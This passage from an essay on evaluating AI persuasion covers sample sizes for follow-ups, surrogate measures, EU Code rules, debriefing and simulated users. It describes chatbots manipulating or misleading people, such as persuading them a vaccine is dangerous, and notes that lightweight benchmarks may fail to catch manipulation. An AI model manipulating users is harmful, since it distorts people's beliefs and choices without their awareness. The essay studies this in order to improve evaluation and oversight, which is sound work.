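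| 1.9 points, after most of a year | About 5,400 |
| A 1-point difference between what two models leave behind | About 19,600 |

The study of the 1.9-point effect has to start with about 8,100 participants if a third of them don't return. Testing whether two equal-sized groups differ by half the size of that effect would take about 87,000 answers, by the rule of 16.

Asking for people's opinions beforehand reduces the number of participants a study needs. If first and later answers correlate at 0.7, it needs only about half as many. But the correlation is usually weaker after several months than after ten minutes, so the reduction is smaller for the late measurement, and the true ratio of late to early sample size is probably above 46.

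Hackenburg and colleagues detected the 1.9-point effect with only 2,782 people, partly because participants averaged several conversations each. They were also somewhat lucky. Judging by the width of their interval, an identical study would miss a true effect of that size about a quarter of the time.

### Cheaper ways to learn about lasting effects

Evaluators can save money by following up only a random subset of participants and assigning each of them to a single date, such as one week, one month or six months after the conversation. This shows how the effect fades over time and avoids repeated surveys, which remind people of the conversation. It is ordinary sampling, so it needs no special validation, but following up only a tenth of the participants makes the margin of error about three times as wide. The latest date should get the most people because the effect is smallest then.

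Researchers can also pool results across models. If the effects of different models fade by roughly the same proportion, researchers can estimate one decay curve from all of them and apply it to the next model. Ten studies with 600 returning participants each would provide 6,000 answers. If the pooled results show that 14% of the initial effect remains after ten months, and a new model moves people by 15 points at first, the predicted effect after ten months is 2.1 points.

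Nobody appears to have shown that different models' effects fade in the same way. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o and found almost identical changes in belief, but the repeat had only 115 people and measured beliefs only right after the conversation. Pooling results across models would be most likely to fail for a model that persuades in a new way, such as by remembering its users for months, and follow-up matters most for such a model.

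The biggest saving would come from a short-term measure that reliably predicts the later effect. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. For example, they may judge a cancer drug by whether it shrinks tumours before they know whether patients live longer. For persuasion, the surrogate might be the effect after one day, or how much of the initial effect remains after people see a counterargument at the end of the session.

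To validate such a measure, researchers could compare 30 versions of a chatbot with control groups and measure each version's effect after a day and after six months. If the one-day effects predicted the six-month effects, including for versions not used to fit the prediction, companies could use the one-day test for similar chatbots. A correlation between individual people's early and later changes would not be enough, because the experiment would not randomise how much each person changes at first.

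No measure appears to have passed such a test for AI persuasion. Even the immediate effect, the obvious candidate, is doubtful, because in the older television research larger immediate effects faded faster, and effects on attitudes have not predicted effects on behaviour.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* raises the possibility of an even cheaper evaluation, in which a company counts the manipulative techniques in a model's replies before release. This would work if the techniques closely predicted harm, but the experiments didn't find a consistent link, so for now it would be a poor substitute for measuring effects on people.

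That weakness also affects an exemption in the European Commission's Code. A model is exempt from independent external testing for a risk if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks than a model already judged acceptable. For manipulation, this comparison is useful only if the benchmarks track real changes in belief, and most of the scores that Shen and colleagues examined did not.

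### What to report besides the average

Evaluations should report how many people changed a great deal. Suppose 6% of people who talk to a chatbot move at least 40 points towards its goal, compared with 2% of the control group. The difference of 4 percentage points is a fair estimate of how much more common the chatbot made such large shifts. The 6% alone would be too high, because it includes ordinary fluctuation in people's answers.

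Results for subgroups are useful if researchers choose a few groups in advance because of the harm in question, such as older people for fraud or heavy users for dependence. Researchers can draw half of the sample from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, which makes that group's result much more precise, and then use weighting to recover the overall average. They should report each group's margin of error. Evidence about groups that experiments exclude, such as children, has to come from other sources. Under the Code, companies must report serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and these reports may reveal cases that an experiment would never include.

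Evaluations should report effects on attitudes and behaviour separately because different conversations are most effective at changing each. When measuring behaviour, it helps to let people reconsider, for example by offering the next day to cancel their donation. This would show how many people regret a choice while they can still undo it.

Evaluations should also report how much of an effect remains after a correction. Participants in the DeepMind experiments had to watch a debriefing video, read an explanation and take a quiz. A quiz can show that people understood the debriefing, but not that their beliefs returned to what they would have been otherwise. Researchers could measure beliefs again after the debriefing and a month later, and compare them with those of people who were never misled.

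The last thing to measure is exposure in ordinary use. Before their field experiment, Velez and colleagues replayed real conversations from their participants and checked how often the chatbot would bring up a basic income. Before releasing a new model, companies could do the same with old conversations, if users have agreed, to estimate how often the model would raise a subject or recommend a product.

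But such forecasts need checking. Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic, but only 60% eventually did, and they estimate that reaching even that share would have taken another 11 weeks without their changes to the platform. After release, a company can count relevant conversations directly, and the Code lists privacy-preserving analysis of logs among its suggested methods.

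### Waiting longer than the release cycle

The most practical objection to follow-ups is that companies release new models every few months. The Code treats at least 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, including design and analysis. A one-month follow-up would take all of that time, and the results of a ten-month follow-up might apply to a model that nobody uses any more.

However, a company doesn't have to wait for a follow-up before release if the risk would be acceptable even with no fading. If the risk is acceptable only because the effect fades, the company should have evidence of fading, at least from earlier models. Assuming no fading is cautious for a single conversation, but not for repeated use, where the effect may grow.

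The follow-up can then continue after release. The European Commission's Code generally requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, and sooner if new findings seriously undermine the external validity of earlier tests. Companies could include late results in these updates. In July 2026, officials and signatories discussed using information about real-world use to complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Even after a model is replaced, its results would help predict how long its successor's effects last, if pooling proves reliable.

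Companies can also leave some studies to independent evaluators. The Code commits them to giving some of these evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally bars them from delaying publication by more than 30 business days. Companies could also share one large panel of participants whom researchers survey for years. Public money may fund some of this work. The EU's AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for technical help with risk assessment, one part of which covers harmful manipulation and includes developing evaluation tools (The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*).

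Whether regulators should require follow-ups depends partly on the burden. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work co-authored by the AI Office on how evaluations can be informative without being too burdensome. For manipulation, a reasonable compromise might be to require long follow-ups only for models with large immediate effects, or when a company cites fading effects as a reason not to worry. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended regular revisions, for instance every two years, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. On that schedule, such a rule could first be added in 2027.

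### Leaving people misled

A delayed follow-up is harder to justify after a deceptive conversation than after an honest argument about housing. If researchers convince people that a useful vaccine is dangerous and return six months later, someone may have skipped the vaccine in the meantime. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* rules out causing real harm to participants and uses low-stakes outcomes instead.

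Researchers can partly solve this problem. They can correct false claims immediately and still follow up with participants, which shows how much of the false belief survives or returns after a correction. When little is at stake, they can delay the debriefing. In its 2024 experiment, OpenAI waited until after the one-week survey to debrief participants with audio clips that argued for the opposing side. Participants can also agree in advance that they may encounter misleading material and will learn the details later, though this may make them more suspicious than ordinary users.

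None of these designs shows how long a dangerous false belief lasts when nobody corrects it. Researchers could study real incidents by finding people a chatbot had already misled and offering them a correction straight away. That would show how many still held the belief when researchers reached them, but without random assignment it would be hard to know what they would have believed without the chatbot.

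### Simulated users

Language models can simulate users, which lets a company run thousands of test conversations overnight without misleading real people. These tests can show how often a model tries to manipulate users and which instructions make the manipulation worse. But a simulated user can't forget an argument over several months, hear the opposite view from a colleague or regret a purchase when the bill arrives. Telling it that six months have passed produces only a guess about what a person would then think.

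Even predictions of immediate effects are imprecise. When Shen and colleagues had language models predict how far people's beliefs moved, some models consistently overestimated the change and others consistently underestimated it. This bias could make a dangerous chatbot look safe, or the reverse.

If simulations improve, researchers might still be able to use them to choose which models need a follow-up study with people. To test this, they could have language models forecast what participants in follow-up studies will report months later, then compare the forecasts with the participants' answers. They would have to repeat the comparison as chatbots change, because forecasts that are accurate for one-off political arguments may be wrong for a chatbot someone has used every day for a year.
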